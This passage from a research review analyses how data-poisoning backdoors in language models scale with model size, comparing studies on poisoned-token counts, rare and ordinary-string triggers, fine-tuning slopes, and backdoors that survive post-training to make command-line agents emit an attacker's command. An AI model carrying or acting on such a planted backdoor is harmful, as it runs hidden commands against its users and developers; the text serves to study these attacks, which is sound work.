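Every model in this design trains on the same amount of text, so a fixed percentage of poison is also a fixed amount. At 0.1%, each model sees 100 million poisoned tokens, and comparing model sizes cannot show whether the amount or the percentage matters. Scaling here means adding parameters while the text stays the same, whereas Souly and colleagues follow the usual practice of training bigger models on more text, which lowers the percentage of poison.

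Both meanings are valid. Zhang and colleagues' version isolates model size better, but it trains the smallest model on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on only about 14. Souly and colleagues' version is closer to what an attacker or a developer would want to know.

Extrapolation to larger models depends heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage or a fixed amount of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues lowered the percentage in steps and found that the gibberish backdoor clearly worked at 0.001% and above, even after they had trained the models to be helpful and harmless. If 0.001% were the general requirement, an attacker would need 200 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 20 trillion. If the absolute amount matters instead, the 420,000 tokens that worked for Souly and colleagues might be enough.

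The two studies agree quite well on the absolute number of poisoned tokens needed. For Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% of the data was 1 million tokens, and the next step down was 100,000. For Souly and colleagues, 168,000 tokens were too few and 420,000 were enough. Both ranges are compatible with a minimum of a few hundred thousand tokens. This comparison is rough because the poisoned documents had different formats and Zhang and colleagues measured the backdoor after further training.

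The effects of Zhang and colleagues' other backdoors varied more with model size. One made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. This backdoor worked less well than a carefully written request for the prompt in the 604-million-parameter model, but better in the models above 1 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

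Another backdoor was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but it failed at every size. When the models saw the trigger, they produced incoherent replies, even before any safety training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct later learned a backdoor of this kind from a modest number of examples, so the failure probably reflects the limited ability of Zhang and colleagues' models, which had only about 5% of the training that the same designs normally receive. An experiment on weak models can therefore underestimate a backdoor whose behaviour takes skill, even when the trigger is a plain string.

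### Where the percentage may still matter

The argument for counting documents applies to backdoors, and other kinds of poisoning may follow different rules.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. The poisoned text had no trigger and made up the same share of the data at every model size. The largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet the bias after pretraining was roughly the same. If the number of poisoned tokens alone determined the bias, the bias should have grown with model size, unless it was already close to its maximum. After instruction tuning on clean examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15%.

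Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage instead. They corrupted a share ε of the training text and recorded the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fit a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

in which both C and a increased with model size. (Curves with different values of a can cross, so whether the larger model suffers more may depend on how much of the text is corrupt.) Here the percentage is the natural measure, because poisoned and clean text pull the model's ordinary predictions in different directions.

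This suggests a plausible reason why the count matters for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model hardly any examples of other text following it. Adding another billion clean documents therefore does almost nothing to counteract the poisoned ones. By contrast, a larger collection of text contains more ordinary statements about both companies.

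If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples needed should be less constant for a trigger like "marigold", and might grow with the amount of clean text. The word appears in gardening articles, recipes and novels, where the text after it continues in English, and a larger collection contains more of these examples. Souly and colleagues used only rare strings, so their results do not show whether this happens.

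### A baseline without triggers

Small models are less likely to predict how backdoors behave in large models if they can't predict the effects of ordinary training text. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well small models predict these ordinary effects. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text, such as Wikipedia or documents selected for their usefulness on a particular task. They then measured each model's loss (its average prediction error) on six test sets and checked whether the collections that raised or lowered a small model's loss did the same for the 760-million-parameter model.

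Results from small models mostly predicted those from larger ones. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated highly with those of the 760-million-parameter model, although training the smaller one took about 175 times less computing power. The difference is so large because all the models were trained on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, which increase in proportion to model size. Computing power is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows with the square of model size, and (760/57)² is about 178.

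The match got worse at 40 million parameters, with about 370 times less computing power than the largest model. The correlation remained high on four of the test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, the two question-answering sets. So even without a backdoor, how small a model can be and still be a good guide depends on what the researchers measure.

Khaddaj and colleagues ran a related test on image classifiers, using a statistical method that predicts how a model's loss will change when particular training examples are left out. Predictions based on the largest ImageNet model had a rank correlation of 0.21 with that model's actual losses. Predictions based on a model 1,000 times smaller had a correlation of 0.19 at worst. The small model was therefore nearly as useful as the large one for predicting the large model's losses, but both correlations are too low to predict individual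 cases precisely.

A small model's losses could track the large model's even on tasks where the small model answered no better than chance. Loss changes gradually as the right answer becomes more probable, while accuracy may not change until that answer overtakes the others. The same could apply to backdoors. A small model that never switches to German might still assign German slightly more probability after the trigger. Measuring only attack success would miss this shift, which might predict what a larger model would do.

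This baseline is encouraging, but it covers a different kind of change. Khaddaj and colleagues replaced whole collections of text and measured average losses, whereas a backdoor changes a tiny part of the text and affects rare inputs. Two models can agree closely on average and still differ on the few prompts that contain a trigger. A high correlation is also evidence that effects move in the same direction, but they could still differ in size. The largest language model in the comparison was only slightly bigger than the smallest one that Souly and colleagues trained.

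### How far the constant number extends

Souly and colleagues provide strong evidence that backdoor results transfer from small models to large ones when the trigger is a rare string and the behaviour is very simple. The backdoor appeared at all four sizes, and the number of documents needed showed no upward trend as parameters and training text both increased 22-fold. Tests on the 600-million-parameter model alone would have predicted the outcome at 13 billion parameters well, though they would have slightly underestimated the backdoor's effect. The old assumption that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data would have made the prediction wrong by a factor of about 20.

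Despite the number of experiments, only the gibberish backdoor was tested across several model sizes in pretraining. The experiments on language switching and compliance with harmful requests support the claim about clean data, but each behaviour was tested in too few models to show a trend with size. Gibberish is also the behaviour least likely to reveal such a trend, since even a very weak model can produce it.

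Souly and colleagues' results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed would also stay constant across model sizes for triggers that need interpretation, because the triggers they tested needed none. If the trigger were that the writer seems to be a child, a 600-million-parameter model might need thousands of poisoned documents and a 13-billion-parameter model fewer than 250.

As of early October 2026, no replication of the pretraining experiment had been found for models larger than 13 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers only models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and among them attack success rises with model size.

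## Fine-tuning 24 models on poisoned data, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can compare many more models with it. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series: Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. All the models had already been through safety training. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same poisoned examples and measured how much of the behaviour it picked up, whereas the pretraining experiments had looked for the number of poisoned documents that a backdoor needs.

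They built three datasets of 5,000 examples each and poisoned 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the examples (0 to 100). In one dataset, the poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests. In another, they were questions about Joe Biden with hostile answers that Anthropic's Claude 3 wrote in the style of a Fox News presenter. The clean examples in both were passages from books. The third dataset contained the programming tasks mentioned earlier, with safe code for 2024 and flawed code for 2025.

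Only the code dataset contains a trigger. Models trained on the harmful answers are meant to comply with harmful requests whatever else is in the prompt. The name "Biden" might work as a trigger, but the researchers asked the models only about Biden, so they could not tell whether the hostility was limited to him. The paper's main finding, that larger models are more susceptible to data poisoning, therefore comes mostly from experiments without a backdoor.

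The code dataset is probably also the hardest to learn from. Book passages don't contradict harmful answers, but the code dataset contains at least 4,900 safe answers to similar tasks and at most 100 flawed ones, so a model has to learn that the year determines which kind to give.

### A score that rewards good code

Bowen and colleagues trained every open model for five epochs, or passes through the data, at the same learning rate. The learning rate mattered a lot in Souly and colleagues' runs, so a rate that suited large models better than small ones could by itself create a trend across model sizes. To save memory, Bowen and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They think full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, but they did not check.

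After each epoch, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the replies. For harmful requests, the score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model refuses and how specific and convincing its reply is. For questions about Biden, it runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a specific and persuasive attack on him. For code, −1 means good safe code, 0 means a useless reply and 1 means good code with the flaw. A model's "learned" score is its score after the epoch minus its score before fine-tuning.

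They included quality on purpose, because a model has to be both willing and able to do harm before anyone can misuse it. However, this makes it hard to tell whether a larger model learned the backdoor better or simply writes better code. Suppose that a model's code has quality *q*, between 0 and 1, and that a share *v* of its replies to 2025 prompts contain the flaw. Its average score is

vq − (1 − v)q = (2v − 1)q.

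If the model wrote only safe code of the same quality before fine-tuning, it started at −q, so its learned score is 2vq. With the flaw in 20% of replies, a model with quality 0.5 gets a learned score of 0.20 and a model with quality 0.9 gets 0.36, although the backdoor works equally often in both. (This calculation follows the researchers' description of the score. The formula in the longer version of their paper, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), would give terrible safe code the top score, so it presumably contains a misprint.)

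The researchers tested each model twice on every task, once for each year, but they report a single score and do not explain how it combines the two replies. They also do not report an attack success rate or a false-trigger rate. A model that had started writing flawed code for both years might therefore be hard to distinguish from one with a working backdoor.

### The slope on model size

To estimate the effect of size, Bowen and colleagues fitted the equation

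learned score = α + ρ + β × log N,

where N is the number of parameters, α is a separate baseline for each model series and ρ is a separate baseline for each poisoning rate. The slope β is the effect of size. Because each series has its own baseline, β comes from comparing small and large models within a series, such as two Qwen 2 models, and differences between developers do not affect it directly.

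The researchers do not specify the base of the logarithm, but they very probably used the natural logarithm, because the marks on their chart's size axis (1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters) increase by a factor of about 2.7 each time. If so, a tenfold increase in size raises the predicted score by 2.3 × β. The table gives the results after the fifth epoch, with the last column calculated from β.

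| Poisoned behaviour | Trigger | β | Standard error | p-value | Predicted rise for a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | None | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Biased sentiment | None | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Flawed code | Stated year | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect. The evidence for an effect is therefore strong for harmful answers, moderate for biased sentiment and weak for code, the only backdoor. The slope for code was positive after each of the five epochs and came closest to statistical significance after the second, with p = 0.056. But all five slopes come from the same training runs, so they are not independent evidence.

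The effect of quality on the score could also explain a slope this small. A slope of 0.024 adds up to about 0.09 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which is less than the 0.16 that better code alone added in the example above.

Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the effect of model size shrinks when poison is rarer, which would make the effect less worrying in practice. They found no sign of this for code. For the other two datasets, the result changed from epoch to epoch, and they warn against reading much into it. Their lowest nonzero poisoning rate, 0.5%, is at least 140 times the share of poisoned text in the successful pretraining runs with 250 documents. Because every dataset had the same total size, this experiment, like Zhang and colleagues', cannot separate the effect of the percentage of poisoned examples from the effect of their number.

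### Extrapolating the slope to a trillion parameters

Suppose someone wants to use the code result to predict how a model with 1 trillion parameters would compare with one that has 7 billion. The difference in size is ln(1,000/7) = 4.96 log units, so the predicted rise in the learned score is

0.024 × 4.96 ≈ 0.12.

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.024 ± 1.96 × 0.016, or about −0.007 to 0.055. Multiplying both ends by 4.96 gives a range of −0.04 to +0.27. The larger model might be slightly less susceptible, equally susceptible or considerably more so, and the data do not rule out any of these. (If the logarithm were to base 10 after all, the estimate would be 0.05 and the range −0.02 to +0.12, which also includes zero.)

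The true uncertainty is larger than this, partly because models from the same series tend to resemble each other and so are not fully independent evidence. Statisticians allow for this by grouping the errors. Bowen and colleagues write in the text that they grouped them by model, but in the caption to the results that they grouped them by series. If they grouped by series, there were only eight groups, and the usual correction for so few would widen the range to about −0.07 to +0.31.

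The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data. The 24 models span 3.9 natural-log units, and a trillion parameters is 2.6 units beyond the largest model. It is unclear whether to count all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. If only active parameters matter, the predicted rise from a 7-billion-parameter model to Mistral Large 4, which has 49 billion active, is 0.024 × ln(49/7), or about 0.05. That prediction needs no extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiment had 72 billion parameters.

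### Gemma 2 and the differences between series

An average slope predicts the behavior of a new series of models well only if different series have similar slopes. In Gemma 2, however, larger models seemed to be less susceptible.

The researchers singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, and the lowest of eight noisy slopes is likely to be low partly by chance. To correct for this, they used a method that moves each series' slope towards the average, and moves it further when the slope is more uncertain. Gemma 2's corrected fifth-epoch slope was −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for biased sentiment, with probabilities of 96% and over 99.9% that the true slope was negative. For the triggered code it was only −0.011, with a probability of 64%. The reversal is therefore well supported for the two datasets without a trigger, but only weakly supported for the backdoor.

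Without Gemma 2, the average slope for code becomes statistically significant after every epoch except the first, where it is marginal. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on one series. Excluding the least favourable series after seeing the results biases the estimate, so this result does not settle whether size has an effect. The eight series average only three models each, so one unusual model can change a slope considerably.

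Bowen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the reversal. It might be a side effect of distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. The smaller Gemma 2 models might be unusually vulnerable, and the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Or the larger ones might be unusually robust, in which case other developers might learn from how Google trained them.

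If the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model is just unusually weak, the reversal shows that a single small model can be a bad starting point for a forecast, but it is no reason to expect large models to be safer. If Google's training made the large models robust, a frontier developer could get the same result, deliberately or not. In either case, a slope from other series would have predicted Gemma 2 badly. For biased sentiment, the average trend is a rise of 0.09 for a tenfold increase in size, while Gemma 2's corrected slope is a fall of 0.32. A forecast for a new frontier series should therefore have a much wider margin of error than the confidence interval for the average slope.

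Models of the same size from different series can also differ in how robust they are to poisoning. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) compared three models with about 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on data poisoned to make it use a particular phrase. When at most 5% of the examples were poisoned, Llama 2, the newest of the three, used the phrase less than the original Llama or Meta's older OPT model did.

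### GPT models and the triggered code

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, through the company's fine-tuning service. Only GPT-4o mini learned to write flawed code for 2025, and it did so to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned.

These models could learn from so few poisoned examples. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias after five epochs. The models seem to have struggled to learn a behaviour that depends on the year while thousands of other examples showed safe answers. A model that easily picks up an unconditional bias may therefore not pick up a backdoor from the same number of examples, so the steeper slopes for harmful answers and bias do little to make up for the missing evidence about triggers.

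GPT-4o is also more capable than GPT-4o mini, so based on the positive slope it should have learned the backdoor more readily, and the opposite happened. This counts against the claim that a more capable model always learns more from the same poison, but it hardly affects a claim about the average trend. The models' sizes are unknown, and OpenAI's default training settings may have suited one model better than the other. GPT-4o might also have learned the backdoor with more poisoned examples.

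### Other experiments that used triggers

Two other studies tested triggers at several sizes, which makes them more relevant to backdoors than two of the three datasets above.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues used the name "James Bond" as the trigger in Tk-Instruct models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They spread 100 poisoned examples over five of the ten training tasks so that the models would learn to treat negative text as positive if it mentioned Bond. They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data, such as detecting insults. As mentioned earlier, attack success was 40% for the smallest model and nearly 100% for the other two.

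In a second experiment, the same name was supposed to make the models produce useless output on any task. It affected the two smaller models about equally and the largest less. Wan and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract, without qualification, that larger models are increasingly vulnerable. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* limits the same claim to "certain target behaviors".

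Wan and colleagues' two experiments are of little use for estimating a slope, because two of the three models in the first were already near the maximum, and the reversal in the second depends on a single model. Results could also vary noticeably between training runs, so Wan and colleagues had to average three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model to get a fairly smooth relationship between the number of poisoned examples and attack success.

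A more recent study, *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of sizes within one series, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers planted backdoors designed to make the models add a hidden flaw to code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, in response to one of three triggers: a rare string, an ordinary sentence or a single adjective. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the average attack success rate rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion.

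Attack success rose with model size for all three triggers, most steeply for the rare string, from 78.2% to 96.2%. A rare string needs the least interpretation of the three, so better understanding of the trigger is unlikely to be the main reason attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Those models may have learned the link between the trigger and the flaw more firmly, or been better at reproducing the flaw.

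Extrapolations from this series also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Attack success rises 15.6 percentage points from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is 3.33 natural-log units of model size, or 4.7 points per unit. Continuing that line to a trillion parameters gives 114%, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to work with log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the attack success rate, because log-odds have no upper limit. The log-odds are 1.30 at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.46 at 7 billion (92.1% attack success) and 2.79 at 14 billion. These points lie close to a straight line, which gives an attack success rate of about 99% when extended to a trillion parameters. But a rate that is already 94% has little room to rise, so even a correct forecast of 99% would be weak evidence that the slope holds for larger models. A test at a lower poisoning rate, with success rates near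 50%, would be more informative.

In this study, the amount of poison affected attack success more than model size did. For the 7-billion-parameter model, raising the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 10% increased average attack success by more than 50 points, from 45.5% to 97.0%, while a 28-fold increase in model size added less than 16 points. Like Bowen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues trained with LoRA, so neither study shows whether the trend would hold under full fine-tuning.

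### Two explanations and a way to separate them

Bowen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why larger models pick up more of the poisoned behaviour, though they did not investigate the cause. Larger models may learn more from each example, as Kaplan and colleagues had found for ordinary text in 2020. If so, they would learn anything faster, good or bad. Alternatively, fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models, in which case the effect should appear only for behaviour that safety training discourages.

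To separate the two explanations, Bowen and colleagues propose testing whether the slope is steeper for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. A researcher could, for example, train models of several sizes to answer in German after "marigold", and train fresh copies to comply with harmful requests after the same word. If larger models just learn faster, attack success should rise with size in both cases. If the cause is weaker safety training, attack success should rise with size only for the harmful requests. The researcher would need to choose the number of examples so that both behaviours start at a similar success rate, since a behaviour already near 0% or 100% will show almost no slope. She should also record separately whether the behaviour appears and how good the reply is. Repeating the test on versions of the models without safety training would be a useful check, because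 any remaining effect of size could not come from safety training.

Comparing the existing slopes gives only weak evidence for the explanation based on safety training, because the three scores have different ranges and reward quality in different ways. The slope was steepest for harmful answers, which fits the explanation, since refusing harmful requests is a central aim of that training.

Evidence from the other studies fits the faster-learning explanation better. In Wan and colleagues' first experiment, larger models were more susceptible to poisoning that made them misjudge the tone of a text, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. They also found that training for more epochs made the poison more effective. Larger models and models trained for longer both fit the training data more closely, so the two effects could have the same cause. However, faster learning does not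 explain why their largest model was the least affected in the second experiment, or why larger Gemma 2 models were less susceptible.

How far the result extrapolates depends on which explanation is right. If larger models learn more from each example, the effect should have the same direction in frontier models, for both harmless and harmful backdoors, as long as developers fine-tune them in similar ways. If the effect comes from how easily safety training wears off, it depends on the safety training methods developers used up to 2024, and a slope measured on models from that period could be out of date for newer models of any size.

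## Backdoors that pass from pretraining into command-line agents, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor during pretraining, before the models were trained to act as assistants. A commercial model goes through much more training after pretraining, and an attacker who poisons web text needs the backdoor to survive it. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to the finished model in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their finished models were agents, which carry out tasks by writing commands for a computer to run.

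The researchers trained models with Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture from scratch, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. At most 0.1% of the text was poison, or roughly 500,000 short documents. Post-training used no poisoned data and had three stages. The models learned first from worked examples of command-line tasks and general instructions, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. The main experiments used three random seeds for each model.

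The backdoor was meant to make the agent write one fixed command chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which the researchers call an ordinary-string trigger. An attacker has to put the rare string somewhere the agent will read it, but someone at the targeted company might type such a path in an everyday request.

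After all three stages, the ordinary-string trigger had an attack success rate of 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The rates for the rare string were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. On 300 ordinary command-line tasks, no poisoned agent wrote the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks.

The two triggers are hard to compare because the researchers tested them on different requests. They attached the rare string to unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The file paths came in requests to set up a machine, which are closer to what the attacker's command does. This difference may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The researchers also searched the agents' replies for the command and did not let the agents run it, although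 an AI judge rated over 90% of a sample of these commands as working.

### One success in 32 attempts

In the rates above, a prompt counts as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 replies. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure is reasonable for judging the danger, but it distorts comparisons between model sizes.

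If every attempt on every prompt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)³², which gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/32).

The table compares the single-attempt rates that this formula implies with the ones the researchers measured.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success within 32 attempts | Range over three runs | Single attempt, if all prompts were alike | Single attempt, measured |
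|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.13% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 0.35% | 1.8% |

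The measured rates are higher because prompts differ in how often they produce the command. Suppose half the prompts always produce it and the other half never do. The success rate is then 50% whether the model gets one attempt or 32. If every prompt instead worked half the time, at least one of 32 attempts would almost always succeed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed this effect in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, for mathematical problems and for attempts to get past models' safety training. On any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many prompts falls much more slowly if some of them have a very low chance of success.

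Dividing the measured single-attempt rate by the 32-attempt rate gives the average share of attempts that succeeded on prompts where at least one did. For the ordinary-string trigger, that share is about 5% in the smallest model, 21% in the middle one and 55% in the largest, or roughly 2, 7 and 18 attempts out of 32. The larger models therefore responded to the trigger on more prompts and did so more reliably, but the 32-attempt rate reflects only the increase in the number of prompts.

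How steep the trend looks also depends on the number of attempts. With 32 attempts, the largest model's success rate is 7 times the smallest model's, and each step up in size adds about 40 percentage points. With one attempt, it is about 70 times the smallest model's, and the first step adds 10 points and the second 40. The researchers see no sign of success levelling off, but the largest model's 32-attempt rate of 92.7% is already close to the maximum, so the single-attempt rate is more useful for testing a forecast.

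In practice, an agent would meet the trigger in many different requests, not 32 times in the same one. This makes the attack more likely to succeed at least once. In the least successful run at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.5% of single attempts produced the command. At that rate, 32 different requests would produce it at least once about 38% of the time, compared with 24.4% for 32 attempts at one request. (This assumes that the same run was lowest on both measures.)

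A prompt that fails 32 times may still work on another attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* makes this point about agent tests in general. For example, a prompt with a 5% chance of working on each attempt has about a 19% chance of failing all 32.

Results varied widely between runs. For the ordinary-string trigger, the best run of the smallest model scored higher than the worst run of the middle one, but every run of the largest model scored higher than every run of the other two. For the rare string, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap. With only one run per size, a researcher might have found either a slight fall from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters or a rise from 0.5% to 83.5%.

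### Stating the rule or showing examples

All these results come from poisoned documents that describe the link between the trigger and the command in prose, as a fact. The researchers also tried poisoned transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The transcripts worked far less well. After all post-training, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 3.2% of the time with the ordinary-string trigger and 0.0% with the rare string, and success rates for the smaller models averaged 0.3% or less.

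Backdoors taught through prose survived clean post-training better than those taught through transcripts, even though transcripts look more like what an agent meets in use. The researchers suggest that transcripts teach a way of responding, which clean post-training can easily replace. They think prose may instead teach the model a belief about what the situation calls for, which clean post-training does not correct.

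Other work makes this possible but does not establish it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that training on synthetic documents often, though not always, gives a model what they count as genuine beliefs. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents can change a behaviour by discussing it, without showing any examples. (Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.)

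However, examples can influence a model more than stated facts do. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned models on short profiles of teachers that followed a pattern, such as 80% of the teachers in European countries being men. They added statements that contradicted the pattern for a country missing from the profiles, for instance that nearly all its teachers were women. The statements had a smaller effect than the examples. In GPT-3 models, the statements' average effect was enough to raise a probability of 20% to about 25% at 0.4 billion parameters and about 30% at 175 billion. A model that fully followed the statements would have been near 90%. Model size made little difference to the statements' effect, so this experiment gives little reason to expect the steep rise in the agent experiment.

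Prose may also have worked better for simpler reasons. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the transcripts in 20, so the models saw the trigger and the command together in more varied contexts. It is also unclear whether the models learned the backdoor from the transcripts and lost it during clean training, or never learned it in a form they could use. In the largest model, the rates for the ordinary-string trigger were already 92.0% for prose and 3.3% for transcripts after the first stage of post-training, and the later stages hardly changed them. The researchers did test the models before post-training, but in a chat format the models had not yet learned. It would have been better to test them in the format of the poisoned documents.

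A backdoor taught through examples can survive post-training if the behaviour is simple. Zhang and colleagues used transcripts to teach their models to produce gibberish when triggered, and after post-training the models still did so for up to 100% of triggered prompts. The backdoor may have survived because ordinary post-training doesn't teach a different response to the trigger. The command-line agents, by contrast, learned from tens of thousands of examples which commands fit which requests.

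Graf and colleagues' result points against the advantage of prose. They planted a preference for one company using questions and answers, either with speaker labels, as in a transcript, or without them. After clean instruction tuning, the transcript version still raised the preference by 2.6 percentage points in their 1.3-billion-parameter model, while the unlabelled version had no remaining effect. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Graf and colleagues' unlabelled text did not state a rule and the preference had no trigger, but removing the chat format is evidently not enough to make poison last.

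### Unseen file paths and a shared word

None of the poisoned documents contained the file paths used in the main test. When the researchers switched to paths from those documents, the results barely changed. In the largest model, 50.9% of single attempts succeeded with unseen paths and 50.0% with paths seen in training, compared with 10.9% and 10.6% in the middle model. The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of paths.

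That something could be just the word "anthropic", which every path contained. A model that links this word to the command will respond to it in a new path, just as the model from the German example will respond to "marigold" in a sentence it has never seen. This link doesn't require any information about Anthropic being a company or the path suggesting a machine that belongs to it. The researchers claim only that the trigger is a general pattern in the path. Their suggestion about belief concerns how the model stores the link to the command, and such a belief could be about the word as easily as about the company.

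To help tell these possibilities apart, Meinke and Evans removed the shared words "male" and "female", which the models had to predict, from the statements. In another test, they asked about a country's capital after training on statements that named only the country. Most of the effects shrank but remained, so matching words could not fully explain them. In the simplest version of the experiment, the largest GPT-3 model kept more than half of the effect in both tests, while the smallest kept about a quarter or less. They also cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, which found that larger models' predictions draw more on training text with a similar meaning, while smaller models tend to match strings.

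For the agents, a comparable test would use paths containing the name of one of Anthropic's products but not the company's name. If these also triggered the command, the shared word could not fully explain the effect. A second test would keep the setup requests but put another company's name in the paths. The researchers report no such tests, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the word and how much from the kind of request. Their checks for false triggers in these models used ordinary command-line tasks, which differ from the setup requests in more than the path.

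### Learning the link and acting on it later

The steep rise with size may be compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough at every size, because the two experiments measured different outcomes. A model in the earlier experiment only had to learn that gibberish follows a certain string. An agent has to learn an association, retain it through post-training and then produce an exact command in a chat format that the poison never used. The number of documents needed to learn the association might stay constant while larger models get better at the later steps. The researchers in the agent study favour a similar explanation, suggesting that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

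They also ran a few tests with small, fixed numbers of documents, in which larger models trained on more text. With 250 documents, none of the finished agents wrote the command in about 32,000 attempts. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, partly because the documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, the 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, and even 168,000 were too few for the gibberish backdoor.

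A fairer comparison is with 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. With the rare-string trigger, the 32-attempt success rate was 0.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 1.4% at 4 billion. With the ordinary-string trigger, it was 0.0% at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion. So an amount of poison that was enough to produce gibberish during pretraining had almost no effect on finished agents, which fits the idea that the later steps are an additional obstacle.

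These tests do not show how the number of documents an attacker needs changes with model size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, so the researchers' claim that success rises with size in every configuration does not hold for these smaller tests. The middle model's 20.8% is also higher than all three of its results with about ten times as many documents. The researchers ran each test with a single seed and attribute irregular results at low poisoning rates to noise.

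In the main experiments, all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so the amount of poison cannot explain the rise. But the largest model trained on much less text per parameter than the smallest (25 tokens against about 167), which departs from normal practice, as does the design used by Zhang and colleagues. All three sizes also had the same learning rates, which could explain part of the trend.

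It is also unclear whether the larger models learned the link between trigger and command better in pretraining or were better at using it after learning the agent's chat format. With the ordinary-string trigger, success rates from the smallest model to the largest were already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages contributed little to the difference. Having the models continue documents like the poisoned ones before post-training would help to separate the two explanations. If all three sizes then produced the command equally often, the larger models' advantage would have to come from post-training. Larger models do not always retain more of a planted behavior, since the company preference planted by Graf and colleagues faded most in their larger models.

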